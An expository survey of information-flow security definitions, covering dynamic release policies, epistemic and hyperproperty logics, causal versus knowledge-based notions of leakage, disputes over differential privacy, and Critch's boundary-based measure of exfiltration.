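At line 3, Lucy learns nothing new if she remembers everything. If she is forgetful, she can now rule out 4 and 6. Her set of possible inputs still has four members, because she has forgotten why she ruled out 1 and 3. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) describes a gain in knowledge as the additional inputs that an attacker excludes, and by this standard only the forgetful Lucy gains knowledge.

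An attacker who forgets some of her observations never knows more than she would with perfect recall. Askarov and Chong prove that the set of secrets an attacker with perfect recall considers possible is always contained in the set for any other attacker. But an attacker who knows less can still learn things that one with perfect recall already knows.

The difference matters when a policy changes. Suppose Lucy has permission to see the first two outputs, and Heidi withdraws it before the third. In Askarov and Chong's definition, a program is secure if the attacker learns only what the current policy allows. As a formula, this is

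(secrets the policy forbids her to rule out) ∩ (her set before the output) ⊆ (her set after the output).

Once Heidi has withdrawn permission, the policy forbids Lucy to rule out any of the eight numbers. If Lucy has perfect recall, the numbers she considers possible are {5, 7} both before and after line 3, so the program is secure. If she is forgetful, the program is insecure because {4, 5, 6, 7} is not contained in {1, 3, 5, 7}.

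In a more serious example from Chong's slides, a program shows a user the keywords of a secret nuclear file while she has permission and again after she has lost it. A user who remembers the keywords learns nothing the second time, but a real user may well have forgotten them. A system with changing permissions must therefore be secure against weaker attackers as well as the strongest one. Askarov and Chong prove that a program secure against all of a class of simple attackers is also secure against many others, including those with perfect recall, so it is enough to check that class.

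### When permission ends

Ahmadian and Balliu, in *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, object that this leaves a designer unsure which attacker to choose. In their example, Lucy watches a film during a subscription, which then ends. One program next shows her the film again, while another displays the message "No subscription!". If she has perfect recall, neither of the obvious conditions distinguishes the two programs.

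| What the program shows next | Condition limits what Lucy knows | Condition limits what Lucy learns |
|---|---|---|
| The film again | Rejects | Accepts |
| "No subscription!" | Rejects | Accepts |

The first condition rejects even the harmless message, because Lucy still remembers a film that the new policy forbids her to know. The second accepts the repeat showing because she learns nothing from it.

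A suitable forgetful attacker does separate the programs. Ahmadian and Balliu suggest one who remembers only the last output, but this doesn't work if the repeat comes immediately, because the attacker still remembers the first showing when the second begins. An attacker who ignores the first output and remembers the second would catch the repeat.

They also describe a program that handles salaries. Suppose Alice earns 50,000 and Bob earns 70,000, and both let Lucy see their salaries. The program shows Lucy the average, 60,000. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Lucy Bob's salary, which she may still see. Lucy can now work out that Alice earns 50,000. Askarov and Chong's condition accepts this program for an attacker with perfect recall, because Lucy learned only what follows from Bob's salary and the average, which she already knew.

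Ahmadian and Balliu blame the change of policy. By the time Alice withdrew her permission, Lucy already knew something about her salary, and no policy could make Lucy forget it. They call a change of policy consistent only if the attacker does not already know more than the new policy allows. For attackers with perfect recall, they reject programs with inconsistent changes.

This makes the attacker with perfect recall the strongest again. The condition requires the set of secrets an attacker considers possible to include every secret that the policy forbids her to rule out. If the set of an attacker who remembers everything meets this requirement, so does the larger set of an attacker who remembers less.

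They suggest repairing an inconsistent policy by allowing whatever follows from the new policy and the attacker's existing knowledge together. In the salary example, this repair is permissive because it lets Lucy learn both Alice's and Bob's salaries. When Alice withdrew her permission, Lucy knew only the average, so the program could still have protected Alice's exact salary by withholding Bob's.

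Sometimes a user should lose access to information even if they remember it, as when an employee leaves a company. For these cases, Ahmadian and Balliu use an attacker who forgets the content of earlier outputs whenever the policy changes. Under the resulting definition, the "No subscription!" message is allowed and the repeat showing is not. The attacker still remembers how many outputs there were. Suppose a program outputs 1 twice if a secret number is positive and once otherwise, then outputs 1 again after the policy changes. If that last 1 is the third output, the attacker learns that the number is positive.

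### Erasure and a corrected proof

Some policies require a system to stop using information it once used legitimately. For example, a shop may need a customer's card number until the payment is complete but must not use it afterwards. Ching and Zhang (2026), in *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy*, point out that a set of possible values that only shrinks cannot express such a policy. Once the shop has seen the number, its set contains only that number, but erasure requires every number to be possible again.

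A policy called dynamic release is based on what an attacker could learn from each output rather than from the whole run. It also lets the designer decide whether a program may show information again after that information stops being public. For example, a library's program may show a reader her notes again after she returns the book, but a shop's program must not show a customer's card number again.

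Earlier work had defined dynamic release without a way to enforce it. Ching and Zhang built a type system, a set of rules that a compiler checks before a program runs, and proved that every program it accepts satisfies dynamic release. They implemented a prototype for the programming language Rust and used it to verify versions of a conference reviewing system and the electronic voting system Civitas. They report minimal extra running time.

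In Ching and Zhang's language, a programmer can attach conditions to an output, such as "the auction is over". The output is skipped if any condition is false when the program reaches it. If the programmer attaches too many conditions, the program may silently omit a legitimate output. Ching and Zhang leave the choice of conditions to the programmer or another tool.

Naumann (2026), in *Assuming You Knew*, corrects a proof he and a co-author published in 2018. The 2018 paper claimed that if a program passes certain checks on its annotations, attackers learn only what the annotations permit. The proof had a significant flaw, which he and his co-author announced when they presented the paper. Naumann has revised the definitions and checked the main result with Rocq, software that verifies every step of a proof. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to help write the formal version. People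 still have to judge whether the definitions express what they want.

Naumann's condition for a secure output has the same form as Askarov and Chong's, except that it also allows Lucy to learn that the program has not got stuck. Suppose a program loops forever if h is 4 or more and otherwise displays "Hello". Lucy learns from the greeting that h is less than 4, but Naumann's condition accepts the program. He argues that nobody can observe a lack of progress directly, and that preventing such leaks can be burdensome and restrictive.

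One of Naumann's examples is a survey with a sensitive yes-or-no question. The program tosses a coin, shows the real answer if it lands heads, and otherwise shows the result of a second toss. The policy lets Lucy learn the results of both tosses, and the answer only if the first was heads. The program never shows the tosses, so a respondent can always claim that a "yes" was random. But a program that also showed them would satisfy the policy, even though Lucy could then tell which answers were real. Naumann acknowledges that whether the policy is reasonable depends on the probabilities, which the definition ignores.

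### Formulas about knowledge and time

Programming-language researchers had mostly written their conditions directly as statements about sets of inputs. Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic (2011), in *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security*, expressed them in a logic that already had operators for knowledge and time. Its main operators are:

- Kφ: Lucy knows φ.
- Lφ: Lucy considers φ possible.
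- Gφ: φ holds now and at every later point in the run.

Balliu and colleagues show that K and L have the same meaning here as in the runs-and-systems framework, with the list of outputs so far as Lucy's local state. For a program with only secret inputs, secrecy is the formula

G(for every possible value v, L(the secret was initially v)).

The formula means that at every point in a run, Lucy considers every initial value of the secret possible. This is provably equivalent to noninterference for the programs considered, which can display outputs but take no inputs after they start.

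To allow a release, one replaces "every possible value" with "every value that agrees with the actual one on the released fact". If the three-line program may release only whether h is odd, the new formula requires Lucy to consider 1, 3, 5 and 7 possible throughout the run. The formula is true after line 1 and false after line 2. Another of their programs, which shows the exclusive-or of two secret bits, fails the original formula but passes the new one if the programmer allows it to release whether the bits are equal.

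Model checkers can test such formulas automatically by examining every state that a finite model can reach. Those that handle knowledge, such as MCMAS, evaluate Kφ by checking whether φ holds in every reachable state where the agent's local state is the same. The agent therefore remembers only what the modeller includes in its local state. If a program runs indefinitely, the full list of its outputs grows without limit and doesn't fit in a finite model. The modeller can store Lucy's state estimate instead, as researchers do for opacity, but the number of possible estimates may grow exponentially.

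### Formulas about several runs

Another family of logics has no operator for knowledge and instead refers to several runs at once. The best known is HyperLTL. In it, noninterference says that for all runs π and π′ with the same public inputs, the public outputs are always the same. One can write the secrecy formula above as follows:

For every run π and every value v, there is a run π′ in which the secret starts with value v and Lucy always sees the same outputs as in π.

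*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) expresses knowledge in this way, including one agent's knowledge of what another knows. It also explains why the second formula is much harder to verify than the first. The first mentions only "all runs", so a model checker can run two copies of the system side by side and look for a difference. The second requires a matching run to exist for every run of the system. One approach replaces this check with a game like the one for bisimilarity, in which one player builds a run and the other tries to match it. If the second player can always win, the formula is true, but she may lose even when a match exists, because she has to choose her steps before seeing the rest of the run.

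HyperLTL can express requirements that don't concern any observer's knowledge. For example, a controller may have to be robust, meaning that if the inputs in two runs always differ by at most 1, the outputs also stay close. The K operator cannot represent "differ by at most 1" because it relies on information sets, which divide points into separate groups. Input 1 is close to 2, and 2 is close to 3, so all three would have to be in the same group, although 1 and 3 are not close. Kφ also checks φ in each possible run separately, so it cannot compare two runs at every later step.

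Conversely, *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) gives two main examples of what HyperLTL cannot express. The first is common knowledge, for which many epistemic logics have an operator. A fact is common knowledge between Alice and Bob only if it holds in every run linked to the actual one by a chain of runs that one or the other cannot tell apart. Alice may be unable to tell run 1 from run 2, Bob run 2 from run 3, Alice run 3 from run 4, and so on. A HyperLTL formula names a fixed number of runs, so it can follow such a chain for only a limited number of steps.

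The second example is comparing runs that proceed at different speeds. HyperLTL advances all its runs together, one step at a time. Suppose a program displays a 1 after one step if the secret is even and after two steps if it is odd. Lucy can't tell the two runs apart without a clock, and they are the same to her under K, but HyperLTL's step-by-step comparison finds a difference.

A stronger logic, Hyper²LTL, can express both examples because its formulas can refer to whole sets of runs. However, no program can check every Hyper²LTL formula on every finite-state system. The 2026 paper therefore studies how hard checking is on finite structures, partly because of its use in monitoring systems.

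The tools are also becoming easier to use. Earlier HyperLTL model checkers required models in compact formats designed for machines. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) presents two new tools. HyperPardinus checks properties of several runs on models written in an extension of the logic behind Alloy 6, a language for describing software designs. HyperSMV accepts a wider range of models in SMV, a common format for state machines, and passes them to existing HyperLTL model checkers. Both tools check a model of a system, so they would miss any code error that the model leaves out. Ching and Zhang's type system checks source code directly, but only for policies that its labels can express.

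## Causal influence and knowledge gain compared, 1990–2026

An attacker can rule out possible secrets even if the secret had no effect on what she saw. McLean pointed this out in 1990, arguing that nondeducibility is a theory of how people share information, not of how it flows. He thought a breach requires the high data to be statistically related to what Lucy, the low user, sees and to have causally influenced it.

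In his example, a computer keeps a strict record of what low users do. When Lucy, a low user, enters a value, the computer writes it to a high audit file before writing it to her own file, in case she crashes the machine. If the audit file contains a 7 now, her file will contain a 7 a moment later. The high data comes first and predicts the low data perfectly, so a rule that compares only successive states reports a leak. But the 7 came from Lucy, and the audit file had no effect on her file. McLean's Flow Model, which uses complete histories, can arguably accept this machine because Lucy's own earlier input predicts the 7. He admitted that he had not shown it could handle more elaborate examples.

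### Influence as the result of an intervention

McLean used the order of events as evidence of causation. Judea Pearl's theory instead defines influence by what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. A structural causal model gives each variable a rule for computing its value from its direct causes, perhaps with some random noise. To intervene on X, one replaces its rule with a fixed value x and leaves every other rule unchanged. Pearl writes the resulting probabilities of Y as P(Y | do(X = x)).

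*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) uses a program that stores test results to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. A programmer who pauses the program and reads a negative result learns that the patient reported a negative result. If she overwrites the entry with a positive one, the program's output may change, but she learns nothing about the patient.

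An experiment on mice illustrates two meanings of influence. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes a scientist testing whether a drug kills mice. In a simple model, each mouse always lives, always dies, dies only if treated or lives only if treated. The scientist can't both treat a mouse and leave it untreated, so she compares two large random groups, one treated and one not. Suppose half of the mice die only if treated and half live only if treated. The drug then determines whether each mouse lives or dies, yet about half of each group dies.

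To state this generally, let Y = F(X, U), where U is everything else that affects Y.

- X influences Y in a single case if F(x, u) ≠ F(x′, u) for some x, x′ and u.
- X influences the probabilities of Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′)) for some x and x′.

Influence on the probabilities implies influence in at least one case, because the probabilities can't change if no case does. The converse is false, as the example with the mice shows.

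Tschantz and colleagues proved that interference is the same thing as influence on the probabilities. In their version of noninterference, if two input sequences differ only in their high inputs, Lucy's outputs have the same probabilities under both. They convert the machine into a causal model with variables for the high input, the low input and Lucy's output at each time. The theorem is then:

A machine has interference if and only if, for some fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs affect the sequence of Lucy's outputs.

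This is close to a translation. Inputs come from outside the machine, so setting them by intervention amounts to typing them.

The definition compares fixed sequences of inputs, and this limits the theorem too. Wittbold and Johnson's exclusive-or machine therefore satisfies the definition, even though Heidi, the high user, can signal through it. Detecting her signalling requires intervening on her strategy, as Gray and Syverson's definition in effect does.

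The theorem also lets outsiders look for information flows by experiment. Someone who wants to know whether Google uses a visitor's searches to choose advertisements can't read Google's program or reset it between runs. Tschantz and colleagues prove that, under these limits, no one can be certain of interference from inputs and outputs alone, because a machine that ignored its inputs could have produced the same record. An experimenter can still randomly assign different searches to many simulated visitors and test whether chance could explain the differences in the advertisements they see.

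### Influence without learning

The one-bit cipher is like the mice example. For either value of the key, changing Heidi's message changes the ciphertext. But if a fair coin flip determines the key, the message doesn't affect the probability of each ciphertext, so Lucy learns nothing about the message from seeing the ciphertext.

*Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) describes the usual test for information flow, which replaces a secret with other values and checks whether an output changes. When a design encrypts data, the test reports a flow from the message to the ciphertext. The paper calls this a false alert and modifies the definition to avoid it. McLean suggested either treating encryption as random noise or exempting the encryption program as trusted.

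Influences can also cancel. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) considers a gate that outputs the exclusive-or of two bits, Z and X, where X is a copy of Z. Suppose Heidi types Z and Lucy sees the output, which is always 0. Heidi's bit reaches the gate both directly and through X, but nothing she types changes what Lucy sees.

The copy X is a harder case. If someone sets X to 0 and leaves Heidi's bit alone, Lucy sees Heidi's bit, and if someone sets X to 1, she sees the opposite. X therefore influences what Lucy sees whether Heidi's bit is 0 or 1. Whether X also influences the probabilities of what she sees depends on the definition, at least if Heidi's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Tschantz and colleagues compare two interventions, and since Lucy sees a 0 half the time under both, there is no effect. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) compares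 an intervention with the undisturbed system, in which Lucy always sees a 0, so there is an effect.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed measuring influence as the mutual information between X and Y when someone intervenes to set X, using its usual probabilities. For the copy at the gate, this measure is 0. *Quantifying causal influences* calls the measure unsatisfactory because, without the link from X, the gate would not output 0 for both values of Z. It suggests feeding the gate an independent random bit in place of the copy and seeing what changes. Lucy would then see a 1 half the time.

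Secrecy that depends on cancellation is fragile. If the copying circuit fails and X sticks at 0, Lucy sees every bit that Heidi types. Checking for probabilistic secrecy does not reveal this risk, but tracing each path of influence does.

### Learning after the influence is over

Suppose Lucy intercepts the ciphertext of Heidi's message on Monday, and Carol, who manages the keys, publishes Monday's key on Friday. Lucy can then read the message. Friday's announcement does not depend on the message in either sense, because Carol would have published the same key whatever Heidi had written. Monday's ciphertext did depend on the message, but Lucy learned nothing from it alone.

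Over the whole week, the definitions agree that a breach happened and disagree only about when. Lucy sees two equal bits if the message is 0 and two different bits if it is 1. The message therefore changes the probabilities of the pair. This is interference under Tschantz and colleagues' theorem, which covers the whole sequence of Lucy's outputs.

McLean's Flow Model takes into account what Lucy has already seen, because she may learn something from two successive values that she couldn't learn from either alone. Under its rule, the breach happens on Friday. Suppose the message was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the ciphertext is 0. Someone who knows only the ciphertext thinks the key is 0 with probability 1/2, but someone who also knows the message is certain of the key.

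So although McLean intended his rule to capture influence, under it there is a flow from the message to an announcement that the message did not affect. The message and the key are independent, but both affect the ciphertext, so anyone who knows the ciphertext can work out the message from the key or the key from the message.

### Learning without influence

Consider again the machine that shows Heidi and Lucy the same random key at the same moment, and let the key be one fair bit. Write X for Heidi's copy and Y for what Lucy sees. Then

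P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2.

Lucy knows the key, although changing Heidi's copy of it would not change what Lucy sees.

In both this machine and the one with the audit file, a single source sets a high value and a low one, and neither value causes the other. A causal relation between the two values therefore can't explain why the audit file is harmless and the repeated key is a leak. The difference is that Lucy was entitled to know the number she typed but not the key.

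An influence-based definition can detect the leak if it protects the random bit instead of Heidi's copy, because changing the random bit does change Lucy's screen. McLean's idea of treating the key-generating program as a high input works similarly.

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret that has no source inside the system. In Cynthia Dwork's 2006 example, an attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a survey reports an average of 65 inches, the attacker learns that Gross is 63 inches tall. Gross took no part in the survey, so nothing about her could have affected the result.

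*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* discusses a real case of this kind, in which one can often guess a person's race correctly by assuming that it is the majority race on their census block. The paper calls this an "inference non-attack" because it argues that the Census Bureau intends people to be able to infer a block's majority race.

### The verdicts compared

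In the table, all random bits are fair and the survey publishes an exact average. The first two columns show whether the observer (Lucy or the survey's reader) learns about the protected item, and the last two show whether that item influences what the observer sees.

| What one protects | Nondeducibility | Probabilistic secrecy | Influence in a single case | Influence on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
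| Message, if Lucy sees only the ciphertext | Holds | Holds | Yes | No |
| Heidi's bit at the gate | Holds | Holds | No | No |
| The machine's copy of that bit | Holds | Holds | Yes | Definitions differ |
| Message, if Lucy sees only the later key | Holds | Holds | No | No |
| Message, if Lucy sees the ciphertext and then the key | Fails | Fails | Yes | Yes |
| Heidi's copy of a key that Lucy also receives | Fails | Fails | No | No |
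| Height of someone outside the survey | Fails | Fails | No | No |

Apart from the disputed copy, probabilistic secrecy and influence on the probabilities differ only in the last two rows, where the protected item is related to what Lucy sees but does not affect it. They differ there because, as *Quantifying causal influences* explains, observing X and intervening on X give the same probabilities for Y only if the dependence between X and Y comes from a direct influence, with no common cause behind both. If Heidi's secret is independent of everything else that affects Lucy's view, then requiring P(Y | X = x) to be the same for every x rules out both learning and influence. The two requirements therefore coincide for strategies, as Halpern and O'Neill found.

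### Who leaked

Statistical dependence is symmetric, so it cannot identify who leaked a secret. If a newspaper prints a secret that ten officials knew, the article matches what each of them knew, so the comparison rules out none of them.

Investigators therefore sometimes use what Tschantz and colleagues call a "Barium meal". They give each suspect a slightly different version of the secret and see which version the newspaper prints. Mapmakers include a false street so they can tell if a competitor copies the map. These methods are interventions, because the investigator sets each person's information from outside and breaks the correlation among the suspects.

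Statistics can sometimes reveal the direction of influence without an experiment if one knows the order of events. *Directed Information* (2026) divides the mutual information between two sequences into a part that flows from X to Y and a part that flows from Y back to X. The backward part equals the average gap between conditioning on X and intervening on it. If Lucy types a uniformly random bit at every step and it appears in Heidi's file one step later, the two sequences share one bit per step, all of which flows from Lucy to Heidi. But if a third source sent both of them the same new random bit at each step, the formula would attribute all the shared information to whichever sequence is labelled X, although neither influences the other.

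In the late-key example, even a complete causal account doesn't settle who is to blame. Heidi's message influenced the ciphertext, and Carol made it readable by publishing the key. Whoever was responsible for keeping the key secret is to blame, and who that was depends on the policy rather than on either definition.

### The dispute over differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee for algorithms that publish statistics about people. Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if

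P(A(d) = o) ≤ e^ε × P(A(d′) = o),

for every output o and all databases d and d′ that differ in one person's record. A typical algorithm publishes a count with some random noise added. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. If ε is 0, the condition is identical to noninterference, and the output reveals nothing about anyone in the database.

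For larger ε, researchers disagreed about what the formula guarantees. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2012 that it assumes the records are independent, and several later papers agreed. McSherry and others replied that it makes no such assumption. Tschantz, Sen and Datta attribute the disagreement to one side reading the formula statistically and the other reading it causally.

They imagine that Ada and her son Byron take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Suppose for simplicity that Byron always has the same disease status as Ada, and that his status depends on hers but not the other way round.

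| Change | Records that change | Largest factor if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters Ada's record | Ada's | 1.11 |
| Someone alters Byron's genes | Byron's | 1.11 |
| Someone alters Ada's genes before Byron's birth | Both | 1.22 |
| An analyst compares cases where Ada's record is positive with cases where it is negative | Both | 1.22 |

Differential privacy limits the effect of a record to e^ε but doesn't limit what the output reveals about Ada to the same amount, because Byron's record is also evidence about her. Tschantz, Sen and Datta prove that it is equivalent to the following condition, in which D_i is person i's record and O is the output:

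For every population, every person i, and every d, d′ and o, P(O = o | do(D_i = d)) ≤ e^ε × P(O = o | do(D_i = d′)).

The condition has to cover every population. Otherwise, it could miss an algorithm that fails only when two people both give an answer that nobody in the actual population gives, because changing one record at a time would never reveal the failure. Replacing the intervention with ordinary conditioning makes the condition strictly stronger than differential privacy. The two are equivalent only if the records are independent or the attacker already knows every record but one.

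An attacker who knows less can learn more, so one who knows that much is not necessarily the worst case. If Lucy already knows Byron's status, she can learn little more about Ada from the survey.

### Why one might prefer knowledge

People usually want privacy because of what others might do with information about them, and an insurer can raise Ada's premium whether it learned of her illness from her record or from Byron's. Correlations can also be much stronger than in a family of two. Suppose 100 people in a survey have infected one another, so that either all or none are ill. With ε at 0.1, differential privacy then allows their shared status to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^10, about 22,000.

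*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) makes the same point about contagion. Removing one person's record does not make the database safe for that person, because other records provide strong clues about the missing one. The safe comparison is with a database without anyone's record. Pufferfish, a framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, instead lets a designer specify which facts are secret and what attackers may believe, then limits how much the output can change those beliefs.

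This approach requires assumptions about how the data arose. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) notes that if the records are independent, differential privacy is equivalent to limiting how much every possible output leaks about each record. This equivalence can fail when records are correlated.

### Why one might prefer influence

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure in terms of knowledge. It occurs if a published statistic lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. Ruling out all such disclosure is similar to Shannon's requirement that the posterior equal the prior. That requirement works for ciphers because an interceptor should learn nothing, but surveys are published to inform their readers. Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful statistic can prevent disclosure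 in Dalenius's sense against attackers with arbitrary background knowledge. For example, an attacker who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height once that average is published.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that comparing beliefs before and after a release counts all learning as a privacy violation, including the discovery that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer may raise her premium after reading such a study, but it would have done so whether or not she took part. Ullman (2021) takes the same position in the title of an online statement, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, which Dwork, Naor and Smith were among those to sign.

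McSherry distinguishes secrets "about you" from secrets "from you" and argues that people can expect privacy only for data they own. Ada's genetic status is a secret about her, but only her own record comes from her. The distinction is useful but doesn't settle every case. In an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie. The link between Alice and Charlie is evidence that Bob joined, although it isn't part of his record. Tschantz, Sen and Datta would limit the effect of Bob's joining instead of the effect of his record, so whether his secret counts as protected depends on which variable one chooses, as with the repeated key.

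### Knowledge with a counterfactual baseline

Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith combined the two ideas by comparing what an attacker believes after seeing the output with what she would have believed after seeing the output of the same survey without Ada's data. Their definition is about knowledge, but its baseline comes from an intervention, the removal of Ada's data. Differential privacy keeps the two beliefs close without assuming independence, although Tschantz, Sen and Datta note that the bound holds for a somewhat larger ε. The definition allows the attacker to learn that smoking causes cancer or how tall Terry Gross is, because she would have learned these things without Ada's data.

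*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) lists results of this kind alongside others that compare an attacker's beliefs before and after a release, and both approaches remain in use. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) studies how much a release can change the probability that a particular person is in a sample of known size. *DP4SQL* (2026) uses a counterfactual database that lacks one person's private information but must be consistent with the database's rules and public knowledge. For example, if the number of students at a university is public, the counterfactual database can't be made by simply deleting a student.

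The choice between the two views also depends on who is making a decision. Tschantz, Sen and Datta discuss a neural network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If researchers trained it with differential privacy, each participant would know that her photograph made little difference to the result. Anyone could still use the network to guess her orientation, whether or not she took part. The causal guarantee is relevant when she decides whether to participate. But if she thinks nobody should build the network, refusing to take part achieves almost nothing, and she has to persuade the other participants to refuse too.

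## Exfiltration across an agent's boundary, 2022–2026

The definitions so far assume someone has already decided which data are high and which are low. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), a post about AI alignment, looks for that dividing line in living systems, from a paramecium to humanity. Critch hopes that a precise notion of a boundary will help people specify what AI systems should respect. He lists several problems where it might help, including confining an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through approved channels.

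### Critch's two measures

Critch divides the state of the world into four parts:

- The inside, V, which he calls the viscera.
- The active boundary, A: the features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls. One can think of them as the system's actions.
- The passive boundary, P: the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls. One can think of them as its perceptions.
- The environment, E, which is everything else.

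The boundary approximately separates the inside from the environment, and the boundary and the inside together make decisions that maintain this separation. The four parts describe the world completely and without overlap. Time moves in steps, and the next state of the world depends only on the present one.

The measures use conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Write V for the inside now and V′ for the inside one step later, and likewise for the other parts. Then, at each step,

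exfiltration = I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E),

infiltration = I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P).

Critch defines exfiltration as how much an agent's inside helps predict the next perception and the next state of the environment, once the current action, perception and environment are known. Infiltration is how much the environment helps predict the next inside and the next action, once the current inside, action and perception are known. Critch combines the values from each time step by taking their average, a discounted average or their maximum.

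The inside may determine the next action without causing any exfiltration, because A′ does not appear in the first formula. The environment's response to that action does not count either, because the action is already known by then. So information that an agent sends out through its own actions contributes nothing to exfiltration. If Heidi tells Lucy everything she is thinking, Heidi's exfiltration is zero. It becomes positive only if the inside affects the environment or her perceptions by some other route.

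Critch's zero exfiltration condition is close to McLean's Flow Model, with the inside of the boundary as the high data and everything else as the low data. Both require that the high data not help predict the next low values. Critch's condition uses data from only one step back, and it exempts the next action from this requirement.

The exemption covers more than deliberate speech. Critch defines the active boundary as the part mainly controlled by the inside, so if Heidi blushes when she lies, the blush counts as an action, and Lucy can read it without exfiltration. In a comment on the post, Scott Garrabrant doubted that the active and passive parts are natural categories, because the inside and the environment may both control a feature, or neither may. He suggested letting the two parts overlap. Critch replied that one could calculate how much each side controls each feature and assign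 the feature accordingly. This would determine whether the blush is active or passive, but not whether Heidi meant to reveal anything.

### A one-bit agent

Suppose Heidi's inside holds one fair random bit that never changes. Lucy is part of the environment, knows the set-up and remembers everything she sees. Five cases show how exfiltration compares with secrecy.

1. Heidi keeps the bit.
2. A scanner reads the bit directly from Heidi's inside and shows it to Lucy.
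3. Heidi announces the bit.
4. Heidi's inside also holds a fair random key, and the scanner picks up only the exclusive-or of the bit and the key.
5. Someone gave Heidi and Lucy the same bit before the run began.

| Case | Largest exfiltration in one step | Is the bit secret from Lucy? | Is Heidi's whole inside secret from Lucy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidi keeps the bit | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Scanner reads the bit | 1 bit | No | No |
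| Heidi announces the bit | 0 | No | No |
| Scanner reads the masked bit | 1 bit | Yes | No |
| Common source | 0 | No | No |

The scanner adds one bit of exfiltration when it reads the bit and nothing afterwards, because the environment already holds the bit. Heidi's announcement adds nothing when she speaks, because only her action changes, and nothing when Lucy hears her, because the formula already conditions on that action. The common source adds nothing because Lucy's copy, which is part of E, already determines Heidi's bit.

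The masked reading counts as a full bit because V contains both the bit and the key, which together determine what the scanner picks up. As with the one-bit cipher, Lucy learns only whether the bit and the key are equal.

When exfiltration is positive, an observer who sees and remembers everything outside Heidi learns something about her whole inside. The converse is false, because in the announcement and common source cases the observer learns something about her whole inside without any exfiltration.

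The result also depends on how one combines the steps. If the scanner reads the bit once in a run of 1,000 steps, the average exfiltration per step is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. An agent that leaked a new bit at every step would have the same maximum.

### What a bit of exfiltration means

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, criticized related measures, in particular transfer entropy. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the conditional mutual information between the past of X and the present of Y, given the past of Y. In their example, X is a new random bit at every step, and the next value of Y is the exclusive-or of the current X and the current Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is then 1 bit per step, although X alone gives no information about the next Y. One could equally attribute the bit to the past of Y, which also predicts the next value perfectly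 given X. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from X and the past of Y together, and that it is a mistake to call it a flow from X.

The same can happen to exfiltration. Suppose the environment holds a random bit and replaces it with the exclusive-or of that bit and Heidi's bit. Exfiltration is 1 bit, because someone who knew the old bit and saw the new one could work out Heidi's. But if nothing outside Heidi kept the old bit, nobody can work out hers. The formula is based on the assumption that the environment remembers its earlier state, which may not be true.

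*Modes of Information Flow* (2018) distinguishes intrinsic flow, as when Y copies X, from synergistic flow, where two sources are informative only together. Transfer entropy adds the two flows. A measure of intrinsic flow alone might tell the scanner's plain reading apart from cases like the environment's exclusive-or, but in 2015 James and colleagues reported that there was no broadly accepted way to calculate the information that comes from one source alone.

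Continuous quantities cause a different problem. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that if Y and Z determine X exactly and the variables vary continuously, the conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite for a wide class of systems. For example, suppose that the next temperature of a room is its current temperature plus a millionth of Heidi's. Someone who could measure both room temperatures perfectly could calculate hers to infinitely many decimal places. The exfiltration would be infinite, and would still be infinite if her effect on the room were a million times larger. Here Critch's measure can show whether there is a leak, but not how large it is. Bian and Bollt propose dividing the variables into discrete ranges and using a related quantity as a proxy for the amount.

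### Would knowledge be a better test?

Critch does not treat every boundary crossing as a violation. When two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, the exchange respects both boundaries if each opens its membrane through its own decision-making process. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a summary of his idea, counts only infiltration as a violation. It describes exfiltration as a kind of mind-reading, which people also try to prevent.

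If the worry is mind-reading, it seems natural to ask what somebody learns. Halpern and O'Neill define secrecy as secrecy from a particular agent, whereas the environment in Critch's formula is everything outside Heidi. Exfiltration is therefore 1 bit whether the scanner shows her bit to an enemy or writes it to a disk that nobody will ever read.

Halpern and O'Neill also let a designer choose which part of Heidi's state to protect, whereas Critch's formula covers her entire physical state. A warm body gives off radiation that depends on the motion of its molecules, so every person exfiltrates an enormous amount of information that nobody cares about. Leaking one secret vote would add a negligible amount to the total.

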